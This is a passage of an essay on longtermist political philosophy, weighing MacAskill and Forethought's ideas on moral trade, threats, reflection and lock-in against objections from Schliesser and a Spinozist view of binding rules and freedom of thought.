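Threats, such as the threat to mistreat animals that another group cares about, could spoil trade altogether. Suppose that a share x of all resources goes on carrying out such threats, and that each unit spent this way does w times as much harm as it could have done good. The future then scores

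(1 − x) − wx,

where 1 is the best possible.

| Harm compared with the good forgone (w) | 1% of resources spent on threats | 10% of resources spent on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 4 times | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| 100 times | −0.01 | −9.10 |

MacAskill guesses that bad things such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good ones. At those weights, threats would have to use up 9 to 20 per cent of all resources to cancel out everything good. Well-meaning people could also lose most of what they have without anyone carrying out a threat, because they would give in to threats and might refuse to make any themselves.

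Trade also fails if the few people in power all have the wrong values, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will be worth 5 to 10 per cent as much as the best feasible one. In 2022 he had put the figure below 1 per cent. The prospect of trade is a large part of why he raised it, although he warns that the estimate leaves aside the risk of vast suffering.

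It is unclear whether bargaining should wait for reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that nobody yet knows what they will want after reflecting, so people might accept a fair procedure now that the eventual losers would reject later. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) supports reflecting first. It proves that refining one's values before acting benefits a rational agent on average, and that it can turn a conflict where one side's gain is the other's loss into a bargain that helps both. For example, two sisters fighting over an orange may find that one wants the juice and the other the peel. The proofs assume that reflection takes almost no time or effort, which won't hold if a rival might seize control in the meantime. Both arguments are compatible with agreeing now on how to share power and deciding later how to use it.

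### Replies to Forethought

In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse took questions, one reader took up the essay's comparison of a near-best future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. The reader argued that if the ship will probably miss the island anyway, we should improve the ship, so that society reliably gets better. This is a good objection to anyone who aims for a detailed picture of the ideal future. It is a weaker objection to viatopia, which is mostly a plan for the kind of improvement the reader wants.

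Another reader thought that future people will differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neither good nor bad. Moorhouse answered that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one could still be far better than the present, with joy and freedom in it. He also described a disagreement that reflection might not resolve, between people who want the future's values to remain recognisably human and people who hope for successors with very different values. A lock-in that pleased the first group would be a disaster for the second, though he thinks the two groups might be able to trade.

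Readers also disagreed about when to pause AI development. One wanted a pause as soon as possible, to study how AI could become a competent moral adviser before people start relying on it. Another thought a pause might do ten times as much good later, once AI could help with that work, but conceded that arguing over the date could prevent any pause at all.

### Who gave them the authority?

Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement are acting as humanity's legislators without authority or consent, which people now alive haven't given and future people can't give. In an earlier post, he argues that because conquest has helped make values last, anyone should be wary of joining the side that locks them in. He also distinguishes wanting a variety of values from accepting people who disagree deeply, which is one reason he expects indignation and resistance.

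A longtermist can reply that nobody has ever obtained consent from future generations. People impose something on their descendants whether they write constitutions, bury nuclear waste or make no plan at all, so the fairest course is to leave those descendants as much choice as possible. MacAskill says we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and *Response to Torres* adds that after a long reflection humanity might decide never to leave Earth. The longtermist can also argue that people don't need special authority to persuade others, since Benjamin Lay had none when he campaigned against slavery.

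This answer is good on ends but weaker on means, because a ban on settling space would bind people who never agreed to it. Kant's argument that no people can fix its articles of faith for ever suggests a test, which is whether later generations could end the arrangement by ordinary procedures. They couldn't if a small group held a veto. Governments could also ask people alive now for their consent, for example by putting a treaty to a vote.

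Consent wouldn't remove all resistance. The Amish might reasonably refuse to join an open-ended inquiry into whether their way of life is mistaken. A tolerant order could leave them alone, as long as they didn't try to rule anyone else. Even this arrangement requires a fixed limit on what they may do if their numbers grow as fast as Hanson expects.

### What a Spinozist would do instead

Spinoza would probably have thought the long reflection utopian, because it needs generation after generation to put argument before ambition. A Spinozist would look for rules that people would follow whatever their motives. For example, a pause on settling other stars would be safer if governments agreed in advance how to share the gains and could inspect each other's launches than if it depended on everyone's patience.

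Spinoza wanted some rules to be very hard to change. In the *Political Treatise* he compares a king's fundamental laws to Ulysses' order that his crew tie him to the mast. The sailors obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him when the Sirens' song made him beg, and ministers likewise obey a king by refusing commands that break those laws. MacAskill's paradox has a similar solution, since people can bind themselves now against something they expect to tempt them later.

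But Spinoza didn't want the state to dictate people's opinions. He ends the *Theological-Political Treatise* by arguing that people can't give up their power to judge for themselves, so laws against opinions punish honest people and reward flatterers who pretend to agree. He would let people say what they think as long as they obey the law in their actions. He makes an exception for opinions that would cancel the agreement to live under common laws, such as the opinion that nobody need keep a promise. This resembles Popper's exception and is just as easy to abuse. Spinoza's model of a free city was Amsterdam, though his friend Koerbagh had recently died there while imprisoned for blasphemy. Spinoza says people there ask about a stranger's wealth and honesty before lending him money, but not about his religion.

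Freedom of thought would bring some of the benefits of the long reflection without a special era for it. People would argue while getting on with their lives, and could change their laws when an argument persuaded enough of them. Progress would be slower and less certain than MacAskill hopes, but other changes in the world wouldn't have to wait for it.

Machines that could enforce any law without human help would undermine this plan, because Spinoza relied on rulers needing their subjects. A Spinozist today would therefore have reason to keep armies and police forces dependent on large numbers of people who can refuse an order. That dependence would leave good governments vulnerable as well as bad ones. Spinoza began the *Political Treatise* only a few years after a crowd acting without orders killed the de Witts.
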